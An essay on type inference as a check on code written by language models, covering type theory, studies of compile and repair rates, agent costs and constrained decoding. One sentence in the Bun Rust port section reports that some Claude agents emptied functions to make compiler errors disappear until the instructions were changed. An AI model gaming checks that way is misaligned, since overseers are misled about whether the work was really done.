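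Code meant to work for every monad also needs a polymorphic parameter, and it runs into a further limit on what type variables can stand for. A monad is a type operator, such as `list` or `option`, with two operations. Its `return` wraps a plain value, and its `bind` passes the contents of a wrapped value to a function that produces another wrapped value. The next function takes a list of wrapped values and returns one wrapped list.

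```ocaml
let rec sequence return bind ms =
  match ms with
  | [] -> return []
  | m :: rest ->
    bind m (fun x ->
      bind (sequence return bind rest) (fun xs ->
        return (x :: xs)))
```

The outer `bind` passes a single element x, and the inner one passes a list xs. Because `bind` is a parameter, x and xs must have the same type, but `x :: xs` requires xs to be a list whose elements have x's type, so the occurs check fails again. A quantified type for `bind` would need a variable m standing for a type constructor, as in `'a m`, but Hindley–Milner type variables stand only for complete types.

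Programmers in Elm write a separate version for each operator. OCaml programmers can use a functor, which is a function from modules to modules:

```ocaml
module type Monad = sig
  type 'a t
  val return : 'a -> 'a t
  val bind : 'a t -> ('a -> 'b t) -> 'b t
end

module Sequence (M : Monad) = struct
  let rec run ms =
    match ms with
    | [] -> M.return []
    | m :: rest ->
      M.bind m (fun x ->
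        M.bind (run rest) (fun xs -> M.return (x :: xs)))
end
```

The body is almost unchanged. It passes because the signature `Monad` gives the types that inference could not determine. Version 5.5 also lets an ordinary function take a module as an argument, provided the module is known at compile time.

The last example has little to do with quantifiers. In Python, `sorted([-1, x, 1])[1]` limits x to the range from −1 to 1, since the middle of the three sorted numbers is the answer. A close OCaml translation is

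```ocaml
let clamp x = List.nth_opt (List.sort compare [-1; x; 1]) 1
let y = clamp 5 + 1
```

`List.nth_opt` returns an `option`, which is either a value or `None` if the index is out of range. The index is always in range here, but the type of `List.sort` does not record that sorting preserves length, so the checker rejects the addition. The program passes with `List.nth`, which returns a plain number and raises an exception if the index is bad. The refusal therefore comes from the library's types, and Elm's standard library has only lookups that return an optional value. The best rewrite, `max (-1) (min 1 x)`, needs no lookup. A worse one returns 0 for `None`, which also passes, but if a later change makes the list too short, the function silently returns a wrong number.

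All five programs can be rewritten to pass the type checker, and most of the rewrites are short. But the author has to know the rewrite already, and the error message "'a occurs inside 'a list" contains no hint of any of them.

### Where inference becomes undecidable

Dropping both restrictions gives System F, a type system that Jean-Yves Girard and John Reynolds invented independently in the 1970s. Its quantifiers can appear anywhere in a type, and a quantified type can replace a type variable. It accepts everything that core ML accepts, as well as the program `refused` above.

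Wells (1999), in *Typability and type checking in System F are equivalent and undecidable*, proved that two questions about System F programs without annotations are undecidable. The first, typability, is whether a program has any type at all, and the second, type checking, is whether it has one particular type. Both had been open for years.

The proof relies on semi-unification, a relative of unification. A semi-unification problem consists of pairs of types (σ, τ) and asks for a substitution φ that makes the second type of every pair an instance of the first. That is, for each pair there must be a further substitution ψ with

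ψ(φ(σ)) = φ(τ)

All pairs share φ, but each can have its own ψ. Polymorphic recursion needs this freedom. The definition of `depth` has type t nested → int, and the recursive call needs t list nested → int. Unification fails because it would have to solve t = t list. Semi-unification succeeds with φ as the identity and a ψ that replaces t with t list.

Henglein (1989), in *On Polymorphic Type Inference and Semi-Unification*, showed that type inference with polymorphic recursion is equivalent to semi-unification, with each translating into the other in polynomial time. At that point nobody had published a proof that either problem was decidable or undecidable. Kfoury, Tiuryn and Urzyczyn then proved semi-unification undecidable, and therefore inference with polymorphic recursion too. Their proof is intricate, and an earlier paper had wrongly claimed that semi-unification was decidable. Vasconcellos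 and colleagues mention work that still questioned the undecidability result in 2003. Dudenhefner (2022) removed the doubt in *Constructive Many-one Reduction from the Halting Problem to Semi-unification (Extended Version)*, with a proof fully checked by the Coq proof assistant. The proof turns any Turing machine and input into a semi-unification problem that has a solution exactly when the machine halts. Ordinary ML typing needs only "acyclic" semi-unification, which is decidable.

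Wells proved that System F type checking is undecidable by encoding semi-unification in it. Extending the result to typability was harder because Wells had to build programs whose structure forces chosen variables to have chosen types. *The Undecidability of System F Typability and Type Checking for Reductionists* (Dudenhefner, 2021) gives a simpler construction, which was also verified in Coq.

Inference is already undecidable from rank 3 upwards, where the rank of a type measures how deeply quantifiers nest to the left of arrows. The annotated `average` has rank 2 because its parameter is polymorphic, and a function that takes such a function as its argument has rank 3. Wells also reports a surprising result by Aleksy Schubert, that typability stays undecidable even if the program states the type of every parameter but leaves out where generalisation and instantiation happen. *What's Decidable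 about (Atomic) Polymorphism* (2021) presents a decidable but much more restrictive variant, in which only a type variable can replace a quantified variable.

Undecidability causes fewer problems in practice than one might expect. Vasconcellos and colleagues built an inference algorithm for polymorphic recursion that needed only one round of unification on every example they found in the literature, and more only on programs contrived as worst cases. The language Mercury also infers such types, and rejects a program when inference exceeds a user-set number of rounds. Wells objects that if compilers give up at different points, one may accept a program that another rejects. That is a serious problem for a language standard but a small one for a filter, which runs one version of one compiler and needs a time limit anyway.

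### What extensions do to principal types

Decidability and principal types are separate properties. Henglein showed that polymorphic recursion keeps principal types although it makes inference undecidable. Many popular extensions lose principal types, so the checker has to choose among several types for the same code, and a wrong choice can make the filter reject a valid program later. Peyton Jones, Vytiniotis and colleagues remark in *Practical type inference for arbitrary-rank types* that most features Haskell programmers ask for threaten the decidability and practicality of inference.

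**Higher-rank types** are types with quantifiers nested inside them. The function `fun f -> (f true, f 'c')` can have the type (∀a. a → a) → bool × char or the type (∀a. a → int) → int × int. Neither is an instance of the other, and System F has no type for the function that is more general than both. GHC, the main Haskell compiler, assumes that a parameter's type has no quantifiers unless the programmer specifies otherwise, according to the *Arbitrary-rank polymorphism* section of its user guide.

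**Generalised algebraic data types** let each constructor of a type fix the type's parameter. Suppose `Int n` has type `int value` and `Text s` has type `string value`. When a function takes an argument of type `a value`, the checker can use the equation `a = int` only in the branch that matches `Int n`. If that branch returns `n`, the function could have type `a value → a` or `a value → int`. Neither type is more general than the other, so the programmer has to state the type.

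**Type classes** let one Haskell operation, such as `+`, work differently for different types. The inferred type of `\x y -> x + y` is `Num a => a -> a -> a`, meaning that `a` can be any type with arithmetic. Inference still mostly works, since the checker collects such conditions along with the equations. It fails on code like `show (read s)`, which converts text to a value and back, because nothing determines the type of the intermediate value and the result depends on that type. Vasconcellos and colleagues point out that adding an annotation can change what a Haskell program does, whereas Damas could describe ML's types as a mere filter, with no effect on what a program computes.

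**Subtyping** lets a value of one type stand in for another, so the checker must solve inequalities, written ≤, instead of equations. Under Hindley–Milner, `fun f x -> f (f x)` has type (a → a) → a → a. With subtyping, its most general type is (a → b) → a → b, provided that b ≤ a, because the result of the first call must be acceptable as an argument to the second. Such conditions accumulate in larger programs. OCaml has subtyping but avoids most of them by requiring the programmer to mark each conversion with `:>`.

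When types are ambiguous, compilers usually rely on the type information gathered so far in the program, so the order of the code matters. Suppose an OCaml program declares two record types, `a` and then `b`, that both have a field `x`.

```ocaml
type a = { x : int }
type b = { x : string }
let get r = let n = r.x in let _ = (r : a) in n
```

When the checker reaches `r.x`, it has no type information for `r`, so it picks the more recently defined type, `b`, and then rejects the annotation `a`. The function would have passed if the annotation had come first. *Omnidirectional type inference for ML* (2025) identifies this fixed order of inference as the reason that checkers reject many otherwise well-typed programs, and proposes an algorithm that postpones such decisions until the necessary information is available.

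Extensions also make the checker harder to get right. The OCaml 5.5.0 change list includes a fix to the checking of patterns with polymorphic types, with the comment "restoring type soundness".

Languages have settled at different points along this scale. Rust and TypeScript are not Hindley–Milner languages, though Rust uses unification inside function bodies.

| Language | What the checker infers | What the author has to write |
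|---|---|---|
| OCaml | nearly all types | types for polymorphic recursion, polymorphic parameters and most functions on generalised data types |
| Haskell with GHC's extensions | nearly all ordinary types, with class conditions | the same as in OCaml, and types that settle ambiguous class operations |
| Rust | types inside function bodies | parameter and result types of every named function |
| TypeScript | result types, local variables and many callback parameters | parameter types of named functions |

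TypeScript is the furthest from Hindley–Milner. It builds on subtyping, and its designers deliberately accepted some unsoundness. A parameter without an annotation gets the type `any`, which turns off most checking of that parameter, unless the project's settings make the missing annotation an error. Rust's and TypeScript's types can both express arbitrary computation, so their compilers stop checking at fixed limits. People still use both languages every day, which suggests that a theoretical guarantee of termination matters little to whether a checker is usable.

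### Annotated code and what inference still adds

The case for Hindley–Milner as a filter is largely that it needs no annotations, but with annotations, type checking can be decidable even where inference is not. A commenter in the OCaml forum thread *Value restriction and mutually recursive functions* points out that inferring types for polymorphic recursion is undecidable, while checking types the programmer has written is fine. The same is true for all of System F. A fully annotated program gives the type of each parameter, marks every place where code becomes polymorphic, and names the types at each use, so the checker only has to substitute types and compare them. For example, applying the earlier function `compose` would look something like `compose [int list] [int] [string] string_of_int total`.

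Wells rejected full annotation on the grounds that functional types grow large and that writing out more than a tiny fraction of them would be too much for programmers. Inria's *Monomorphic let* makes a similar point about OCaml, where some inferred types are huge. Both arguments are about human labour, and a language model can write types as readily as anything else. I think the objection therefore fails for model-written code. One could drop the restrictions, require full annotations, and still have a check that always halts, so inference needs some other justification.

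The best argument for Hindley–Milner type checking as a filter is that it computes a type from the code alone, regardless of what the author believes about it. The following function is supposed to reverse a list by moving its elements one at a time onto `acc`.

```ocaml
let rec rev xs acc =
  match xs with
  | [] -> []
  | x :: rest -> rev rest (x :: acc)
```

The third line should return `acc`. As written, the function always returns the empty list. OCaml accepts it and infers `'a list -> 'a list -> 'b list`. The result must be a `'b list` for every type `'b`, but the inputs contain no values of type `'b`, so the result can only be the empty list. If a model had annotated the function with the intended type, `'a list -> 'a list -> 'a list`, the checker would have accepted that too, since it is an instance of the inferred type, and the function's type would no longer have revealed the bug.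 A filter that only accepts or rejects programs misses the bug in both cases. A filter that compares the inferred type with the expected one could flag it, but it would also raise some false alarms, because harmless functions are often more general than their task requires.

Annotations can also be faulty. A wrong one causes the checker to reject a correct function body, and a weak one passes but guarantees nothing. In an example from the OCaml manual, the checker accepts the annotation `'a -> 'b -> 'c` on a function that adds two integers. The annotation appears to mean that the function works for all types, but without explicit quantifiers OCaml treats each variable as a type to be inferred, and it infers `int` for all three. Writing `'a 'b 'c. 'a -> 'b -> 'c` does require the function to work for all types, so the checker rejects it. A filter that merely required annotations would have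 to guard against weak ones like the first.

Type inference also saves tokens. It saves few when the omitted annotation is as short as `int list -> int`, but many compared with fully annotated System F, where each use of a polymorphic function must list its type arguments. Tokens are cheap, so this seems to me the weakest of the three advantages.

The reply to all this is that annotations state what the author wants, which no amount of inference can recover from the code. Suppose the task is to find the total length of some strings, and the model writes

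```ocaml
let total_length words = List.map String.length words
```

This function returns a list of lengths without adding them up. Inference gives it the type `string list -> int list`, and the checker accepts it. If other code uses the result as a number, the checker reports a type error there. If the function is the whole submission, the checker can catch the mistake only if it is given the intended type, `string list -> int`.

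The value of a stated type as evidence depends on who wrote it. A model that has misread the task may well write an annotation that matches its misreading, so the annotation and the code will agree. A type that comes from the user, or from existing code that calls the function, is independent evidence. Hindley–Milner languages can check code against such a type without giving up inference. For example, an OCaml interface file can contain the line `val total_length : string list -> int`. The compiler infers the principal type of the model's function and accepts the function only if the stated type is an instance of that principal type.

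## Checking finished programs from a language model

The simplest filter is a short script that compiles each program after the model finishes it. If the program compiles within a time limit, the script sends it to the tests if there are any, and otherwise to the user. If compilation fails, the script can discard the program and ask the model for another, or send the code back with the compiler's error message and ask for a correction.

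If a script discards programs that fail to compile, and every attempt has the same chance c of failing, it needs 1/(1−c) attempts on average to get one that compiles, or 1.33 when c is a quarter. Sending the error back to the model instead takes more tokens per attempt, because the model has to read its code and the message, but it keeps a program that may need only a one-line fix.

The filter is nearly redundant where good tests exist, since a program has to compile before anyone can test it. It matters for code with few or no tests. Researchers can measure how well it would work there by taking tasks that have tests, using the tests to find the wrong programs, and counting how many of those the compiler rejects.

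### How many wrong programs fail to compile

*Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct figures for Hindley–Milner languages. Its evaluation, FPEval, has 721 programming tasks from the exercise website LeetCode (184 easy, 346 medium and 191 hard). Three OpenAI models wrote one program for each task in Haskell, OCaml, Scala and Java. Scala and Java are not Hindley–Milner languages, and Java served as the baseline.

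LeetCode has no starter code for Haskell or OCaml, so the researchers built a translator that turns its Python templates into typed function headers. For example, a Python `List[List[int]]` becomes `[[Int]]` in Haskell. The models' code therefore had to fit a type that came from the task, which is the more favourable case for a type checker. The researchers then compiled each program and ran it on LeetCode's public test cases and on others that GPT-4o helped write.

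The first four rows below give the results for GPT-5, and the last two follow from them by division.

| GPT-5 | Haskell | OCaml | Scala | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests | 42.34% | 52.16% | 58.36% | 61.14% |
| Fails a test | 32.63% | 33.38% | 32.37% | 27.48% |
| Does not compile | 24.28% | 13.73% | 9.27% | 4.62% |
| Runs out of time | 0.76% | 0.72% | 0% | 6.76% |
| Correct among programs that compile | 55.9% | 60.5% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
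| Wrong programs that the compiler rejects | 42.1% | 28.7% | 22.3% | 11.9% |

Rejecting programs that do not compile raises the share of correct programs from 42.3% to 55.9% in Haskell and from 52.2% to 60.5% in OCaml. In the filter formula, r is about 0.42 for Haskell and 0.29 for OCaml. Filtering reduces Haskell's gap behind Java from 19 percentage points to 8. The check achieves these gains without tests, but about four in ten of the accepted programs are still wrong in each language.

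These values of r assume that every rejected program was wrong. Nobody could run those programs to check, and a few may have been safe code that Hindley–Milner rejects, which would make the true r a little lower. The 55.9% and 60.5% figures do not depend on this assumption because they count only programs that compiled.

A larger uncertainty is how much of the effect comes from types. The category "does not compile" includes syntax errors, which any parser would catch, and Lang and colleagues do not separate them from type errors in these figures. In TypeScript, 94% of compilation errors were type errors, but models have been trained on far less OCaml and Haskell and may make syntax errors more often in those languages. The difference between a syntax error and a type error can also be small. A model that leaves out `rec` from a recursive OCaml function has written grammatical code, and the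 checker rejects it only because the function's name has no type inside its own body.

*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) found that missing imports and incompatible parameter types cause most compilation errors in model-written code in all the languages it covers, none of which has a Hindley–Milner type system. In C++, missing imports alone made up 56.6% of the errors. In Rust, 16.7% concerned ownership and lifetimes, the rules for when memory may be used and freed. ML's type system has no such rules. A missing import makes a program unusable, but one line repairs it, so a filter that discards such programs loses code that is easy to fix.

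Most wrong programs compile. If every OCaml program in GPT-5's batch that failed to compile had been correct instead, only 29% of the failures would have disappeared. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* asks readers to imagine 94% of their failures going away, but that figure is a share of compilation errors.

The comparison with Java probably exaggerates how badly models write functional code. Lang and colleagues compared tasks published before and after the end of GPT-4o's training data. On the newer tasks, GPT-4o's pass rate in Java fell from 52.0% to 32.8%, while its rates in OCaml and Haskell stayed level, so some of the Java lead seems to come from solutions the model had memorized. The researchers also switched off GPT-5's reasoning, which put it at a disadvantage in all four languages.

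### The same check with weaker and stronger authors

r should fall as models learn to avoid type errors, and in OCaml it did. The compiler rejected 48% of GPT-3.5's wrong programs, 33% of GPT-4o's and 29% of GPT-5's. In Haskell the figures were 30%, 29% and 42%. The share of Haskell programs that failed a test dropped from 50% to 33% over the three generations, while the share that did not compile hardly changed, so compilation errors made up a larger share of the remaining failures.

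A study of university homework shows a clearer contrast. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026) gave nine models the ten OCaml assignments, 53 tasks in all, from a second-year course at McGill University, and had each model attempt every assignment five times. The top grade, "mastery", went to programs that passed every test, used the required techniques and contained nothing unnecessary. The table below covers six of the nine models, and its last two columns are again calculated by division.

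| Model | Mastery | Does not compile | Mastery among programs that compile | Answers below mastery that do not compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73.6% | 8.7% | 81% | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% | 12.1% | 81% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 11.7% | 79% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.9% | 27.9% | 82% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.9% | 50.9% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.8% | 67.9% | 49% | 81% |

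The compiler alone rejects four in five of the weakest model's answers that fall below mastery, and between a third and two fifths of such answers from the three strongest models. Gemini 2.0 Flash does much worse than those three before the check but just as well after it, so nearly all of its deficit came from code that would not compile. The last column understates how well the compiler catches incorrect answers, because some answers below mastery worked but lost marks for their design.

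Most of the wrong answers that compiled were very wrong. Of o3-mini's answers, 12.1% compiled but passed fewer than a quarter of the tests or otherwise received the lowest grade, while 5.7% compiled and received one of the two grades between the lowest and mastery. Even a small test suite would catch most of the answers in the lowest grade, which suggests that a user who is able to write a handful of tests should do so before looking for a stricter type system.

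All of these models are now out of date. Their successors make fewer mistakes of every kind, but the figures don't show which kind has declined fastest.

### Models that infer types themselves

*Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can work out types on their own, an ability that might seem to make the checker unnecessary for a strong model. The test used 188 functions from Haskell's standard library. Despite the paper's title, these are ordinary functions whose types a Haskell compiler infers. The model was given a function's code and the types of everything the function calls, and had to supply the function's own type. The researchers counted an answer as right only if the compiler could verify that it was the same type up to the names of type variables.

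The best models got about 90% of the tasks right. The researchers then replaced the names in every task with meaningless ones. Types such as `Int` became `T1`, functions became `f1`, `f2` and so on, and the code otherwise stayed the same. The best score fell to 55.85%, achieved by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and o3-mini's score fell from 90.43% to 48.40%. The renaming makes no difference to Algorithm W, which doesn't use the meaning of names.

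Much of the models' success therefore came from recognising familiar functions. That makes a model a poor substitute for the checker on buggy code, because a function like the faulty `rev` still has a sensible name.

Reasoning before answering raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 30.32% to 51.06% on the version without names. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would surely score higher. But a type checker gives the exact type of a short function in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to use a model to infer it.

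### Invented library functions

Language models sometimes call library functions that do not exist, or pass real functions parameters they do not accept. A Hindley–Milner checker catches every invented function name, because Algorithm W fails on any variable without a known type. OCaml's standard library has `String.sub` and `Array.sub` but no `List.sub`, so a program that calls `List.sub` does not compile.

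The available measurements come from Python, where type checking is much less clear-cut. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) collected programs from six older models on three sets of tasks that require libraries. Between 8.1% and 40% of the responses used library features that do not exist. The researchers ran two type checkers, Mypy and Pyright, on the programs and gave both tools stubs, files that list the types of a library's functions. The tools flagged between 14% and 85% of the programs with invented features, depending on the model and the tasks.

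Some of those detections were lucky, as the researchers found when they reviewed 200 cases from each set of tasks by hand. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, at least one of the two checkers had flagged 56.7% of the cases, but only 37.6% for the right reason. On BigCodeBench, which covers 139 libraries, the figures were 23.0% and 10.0%. The researchers estimated that static tools could catch 77.0% of the cases on DS-1000 and 48.5% on BigCodeBench. The rest depended on the contents of the input data or on vague instructions, or came from faults in the tests.

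Both checkers also raised many false alarms. Of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged on BigCodeBench, only 34% contained an error, so discarding every flagged program would lose about two sound programs for each faulty one. This happens because Python's libraries were written without a type checker in mind, and their stubs are often incomplete or wrong. In OCaml and Haskell, every library has types that the compiler checked when it built the library.

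A type can still omit information the caller needs. In one of the examples, a program passes a list of pairs to a NumPy function that accepts only a one-dimensional array. Neither Python checker reports an error, because the stub does not specify dimensions. A Hindley–Milner checker would also miss this mistake if the library gave all its numerical arrays a single type.

### Repair from error messages

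A type error message does not reliably locate the mistake, so a model can change the wrong part of the program. Suppose the task is to average a list of decimal numbers in OCaml, which uses `+` for whole numbers and `+.` for decimals.

```ocaml
let average xs =
  List.fold_left (+) 0.0 xs /. float_of_int (List.length xs)
```

The mistake is `(+)`, which should be `(+.)`. The compiler reads `(+)` first, concludes that the sum is a whole number, and complains that `0.0` is a `float` where it expected an `int`. A model that follows the message to the letter changes `0.0` to `0`. The next message objects that the sum is now an `int` and the division needs a `float`, so the model adds a conversion:

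```ocaml
let average xs =
  float_of_int (List.fold_left (+) 0 xs) /. float_of_int (List.length xs)
```

The repaired function compiles with type `int list -> float`, so it averages a list of integers instead of a list of floats. The first error message doesn't rule out this repair, though a good model would correct the real mistake after that message. The checker rejects the repair only if the function has a stated type, such as `float list -> float`.

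Zhang and colleagues measured how well models repair OCaml code from such messages. They used 150 faulty student programs, 50 each with a syntax error, a type error and a logical error. The models received each program with the compiler's message if it had a syntax or type error, and with the homework description but no failing test if it had a logical error.

| Perfect repairs | Syntax errors | Type errors | Logical errors |
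|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 82.4% | 80.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 75.6% | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.4% | 72.0% | 68.0% |

Repair rates were 4 to 8 points higher for type errors than for logical ones. The gap is smaller than one might expect, given that the compiler had already detected the type errors and roughly located them. The errors also came from short, single functions written by students. Zhang and colleagues cite a higher rate for Haskell, 88.5%, from a system that combined GPT-4, fault locations from the compiler, and QuickCheck, a tool that tests functions on random inputs.

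Models had less success with their own errors. Lang and colleagues gave GPT-5 one chance to improve its programs, with two prompts. The simple prompt contained a statement that the code had quality problems and did not pass the tests, but no compiler message. The detailed prompt contained feedback from the compiler and other tools, and written advice for each kind of error. For an OCaml type error, the advice was to check the annotations and make each expression match its expected type.

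| Correct programs by GPT-5 | Haskell | OCaml | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 287 | 376 | 420 |
| After the simple prompt | 301 | 396 | 431 |
| After the detailed prompt | 295 | 391 | 433 |

A net gain of 15 or 20 correct programs is small, given that about 99 of the 721 OCaml programs had not compiled. The detailed prompt did no better than the one without any compiler message, but it also insisted on a purely functional style, which Lang and colleagues think made the task harder. The advice was also generic, and GPT-5 had only one round and no reasoning, so the result doesn't show that compiler messages are useless.

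The Python study shows what can happen to the value of a pass once repair is part of the process. Miranda-Pena and colleagues had o3-mini repair the programs that crashed. With Pyright's output as guidance, the share of GPT-4's DS-1000 programs that ran without crashing rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that were correct rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. Among the programs that ran at the first attempt, 62% were correct. Among those that repair added, the figure was about 19%. (The same model without Pyright did slightly better on both counts, with 85.3% running and 49.3% correct.)

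Some of this difference is expected, since the programs that crash come from the harder tasks. Even so, a program that compiled on the first try deserves more trust than one that compiled after three corrections, so a filter that sends errors back should record how many rounds each program took.

### What the check costs an agent

By 2026 most models write programs as agents rather than in one go. They edit files, run the compiler and the tests, read the output and try again. The final program has nearly always compiled already, so a filter at the end rejects little.

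In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) tested five models as agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. The agents could see the tests and run them any number of times within 40 turns and ten minutes. Accuracy differed little between languages, except that Gemma 4 did much worse in OCaml. The gap FPEval found between OCaml and Java had largely closed for models that could see the compiler's output and the tests.

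The difference now appeared in the number of tokens and turns that agents needed. On the same problem, agents produced between 1.28 and 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python. The median run of Qwen3.6 reached its first correct solution in one turn in Python and six in OCaml. For GLM-5.2, the figures were one and three. Wu and colleagues ran every intermediate version and found that agents repeatedly wrote code that did not compile when working in their weaker languages. Some agents avoided this by solving the problem in Python first and then translating the solution.

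Endoh, in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, Endoh had the model write and then extend a small version of the version-control program Git, 20 times in each of 15 set-ups.

| | Tests passed | Time for both steps | Cost | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 40 of 40 | 75 s | $0.38 | 235 |
| Python with Mypy | 40 of 40 | 125 s | $0.57 | 326 |
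| Ruby | 40 of 40 | 73 s | $0.36 | 219 |
| Ruby with Steep | 40 of 40 | 187 s | $0.84 | 304 |
| OCaml | 40 of 40 | 128 s | $0.58 | 216 |
| Haskell | 39 of 40 | 174 s | $0.74 | 224 |

Comparing Python and Ruby with and without a type checker isolates the effect of the check, because the language stays the same. Adding a type checker raised the cost by half in Python and more than doubled it in Ruby. Some of the increase came from annotations, which made the programs longer. OCaml needs no annotations and had the shortest programs, yet it cost as much as Python with Mypy. Endoh suspects that the model did more thinking when it wrote OCaml. That weakens the argument that type inference saves tokens, since the saving in the finished program is small compared with the tokens an agent uses to produce it.

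The experiment provides little evidence about the benefits of type checking. Plain Python passed every test, so no checker could have improved on it. The program was also small, and one would expect types to help mainly in larger programs, where a change in one file breaks another. The second step, in which the model extended an existing program, hints at this. It took 47 seconds in OCaml and 42 in Python, whereas the first step took 81 and 33.

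In *In Support Of Shitty Types* (2025), the programmer Armin Ronacher objects that the check can make results worse as well as more expensive. His argument concerns an agent's context, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at once. An agent that runs the type checker only when the code already works finds its type errors late, starts to fix them, sometimes goes in circles, and "wastes a ton of context". Running the checker after every edit fills the context even faster. In Ronacher's tests, adding the check to the agent's loop led to worse performance.

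Those tests used TypeScript and Python, and much of the trouble came from complicated types. TypeScript libraries can compute types from other types, and the models of the time could make little sense of the resulting errors. Ronacher praises Go, whose types are simple and strictly enforced. Go is not a Hindley–Milner language, but core ML's types are also simple and strictly enforced. The objection is therefore much weaker against plain OCaml or Elm than against Haskell with many extensions, where types can become as hard to read as TypeScript's.

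The way the compiler's output reaches the model also matters. In the Haskell forum thread *The fastest way to feed ghc type errors to LLM*, a user complains that building a 200-module project prints more than 200 lines of progress messages even when nothing is wrong, and that an agent reads them all at every build. A script that passes on only the errors avoids this. Ronacher got better results from the compiler's plain text than from a language server, the background program that gives editors type information.

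### Sixteen thousand compiler errors

The largest documented case of compiler errors guiding a model is a port to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of Zig. Rust is not a Hindley–Milner language, so the case is evidence about strict compilers in general. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

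Up to 64 copies of Claude first translated all 1,448 files without compiling anything. After they had also worked out which parts of the program could depend on which, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A script saved the errors to a file and grouped them by crate, Rust's unit of compilation. For each crate, one copy of Claude fixed the errors, two others looked for faults in the fixes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The compiler ran once per round, at the start, so the copies did not have to wait for one another or read one another's output.

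According to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, this phase took about 12 hours, mostly overnight. The errors gave the agents a complete list of tasks, each with a file and line, which they could divide among themselves before any part of the program could run. Tests could not have provided this list, because a test suite needs a program that compiles. Early on, some agents emptied functions to make their errors disappear, until Sumner changed the instructions.

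Once the program compiled, it crashed on startup. Getting it to pass the tests took about five more days, ten times as long as fixing the compiler errors. Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks and is written in TypeScript, so it worked unchanged on the new version. On the first run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23.

Review caught some bugs without the compiler or the tests. In one case, a program that compiled passed a block of memory to a C library, then freed it while the library was still using it. Rust normally prevents this, but its compiler can't check what a C library does with memory. A copy of Claude found the bug before the merge, having been shown only the change and told to assume it was wrong.

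The port took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of tokens. After the merge, users and developers found 19 regressions in code that had compiled and passed every test. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig's `assert` always evaluates its argument, while Rust removes `debug_assert!` and its argument from the version that users receive. Here the argument also registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading worked for the developers but broke for some users.

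## Checking types while the model writes

If a compiler checks only the finished program, one early mistake can spoil hundreds of lines before it is caught. Constrained decoding checks the program as the model writes it. Before each token is added, a component called the constrainer checks whether the text with that token could still become a valid program, and blocks the token if it could not.

### Judging half a program

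An ordinary compiler cannot serve as the constrainer, because almost every unfinished program is invalid. For example, OCaml reports a syntax error for `let receipt prices = "Total: " ^`, even though the line could begin a valid program. The constrainer has to check whether any continuation would make the whole program well-typed.

Whether a partial program can still be completed so that it type-checks can depend on small features of the language. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example `1 + myString`. As a complete expression it adds a number to a string, but as the beginning of one it may be fine, because the next characters could be `.length`. OCaml puts most conversions in front of the value. Once a model has written `"Total: " ^ total` and a space, no standard operator can convert the number to a string, so the program can no longer type-check. It still could if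 the model had written an opening bracket, because `"Total: " ^ (total prices` can end in `|> string_of_int)`, where `|>` passes the value on its left to the function on its right.

Logicians call a version of this problem type inhabitation. It reverses type checking, since the task is to find an expression that has a given type, using a given list of typed variables. For a language with only variables, functions and simple types, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For System F it is undecidable. The plain version is trivial in practical languages, because a program can always contain a literal such as `0` or `""`, and OCaml's `assert false`, which raises an exception, has every type. Half-written expressions are harder, because they need a continuation that leads from their current type to the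 type the surrounding code requires.

Nagy and colleagues treat an unfinished program as the set of syntax trees of all programs that begin with it. The constrainer must determine whether this set contains a well-typed program. That is undecidable in general, even for properties that an algorithm can decide for each single program. Constrainers for rich languages therefore accept some beginnings that can't be completed into a well-typed program, or reject some that can.

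### The route from a number to a string

Mündler and colleagues built a constrainer for a large part of TypeScript. Each time the model draws a token, the constrainer checks it. If the check fails, the software sets that token's probability to zero and draws again. With Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model they tested, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. Earlier systems checked the entire vocabulary before each draw. When Mündler and colleagues tried that with their type check, no program finished within five minutes.

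The constrainer is an automaton that reads the program character by character and keeps a set of states that fit the text so far. Each state records the piece of syntax in progress, the variables in scope with their types, the type of the current expression, and the type the context requires. The design depends on the *prefix property*, which means that from every state the automaton can reach, some further text leads to a complete and well-typed program. The constrainer can therefore allow a token whenever at least one state remains after reading it.

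In their example, a model is writing a function that tests whether a text is a whole number.

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` takes a string, but `num` is a number.

| Next characters | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | blocked | breaks the grammar |
| `ber` | blocked | no variable `number` exists |
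| `()` | blocked | a number is not a function |
| `, 10)` | blocked | the first argument would be a number |
| `.toString()` | allowed | the argument becomes a string |

Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`. A constrainer based on grammar alone would have stopped only the semicolon.

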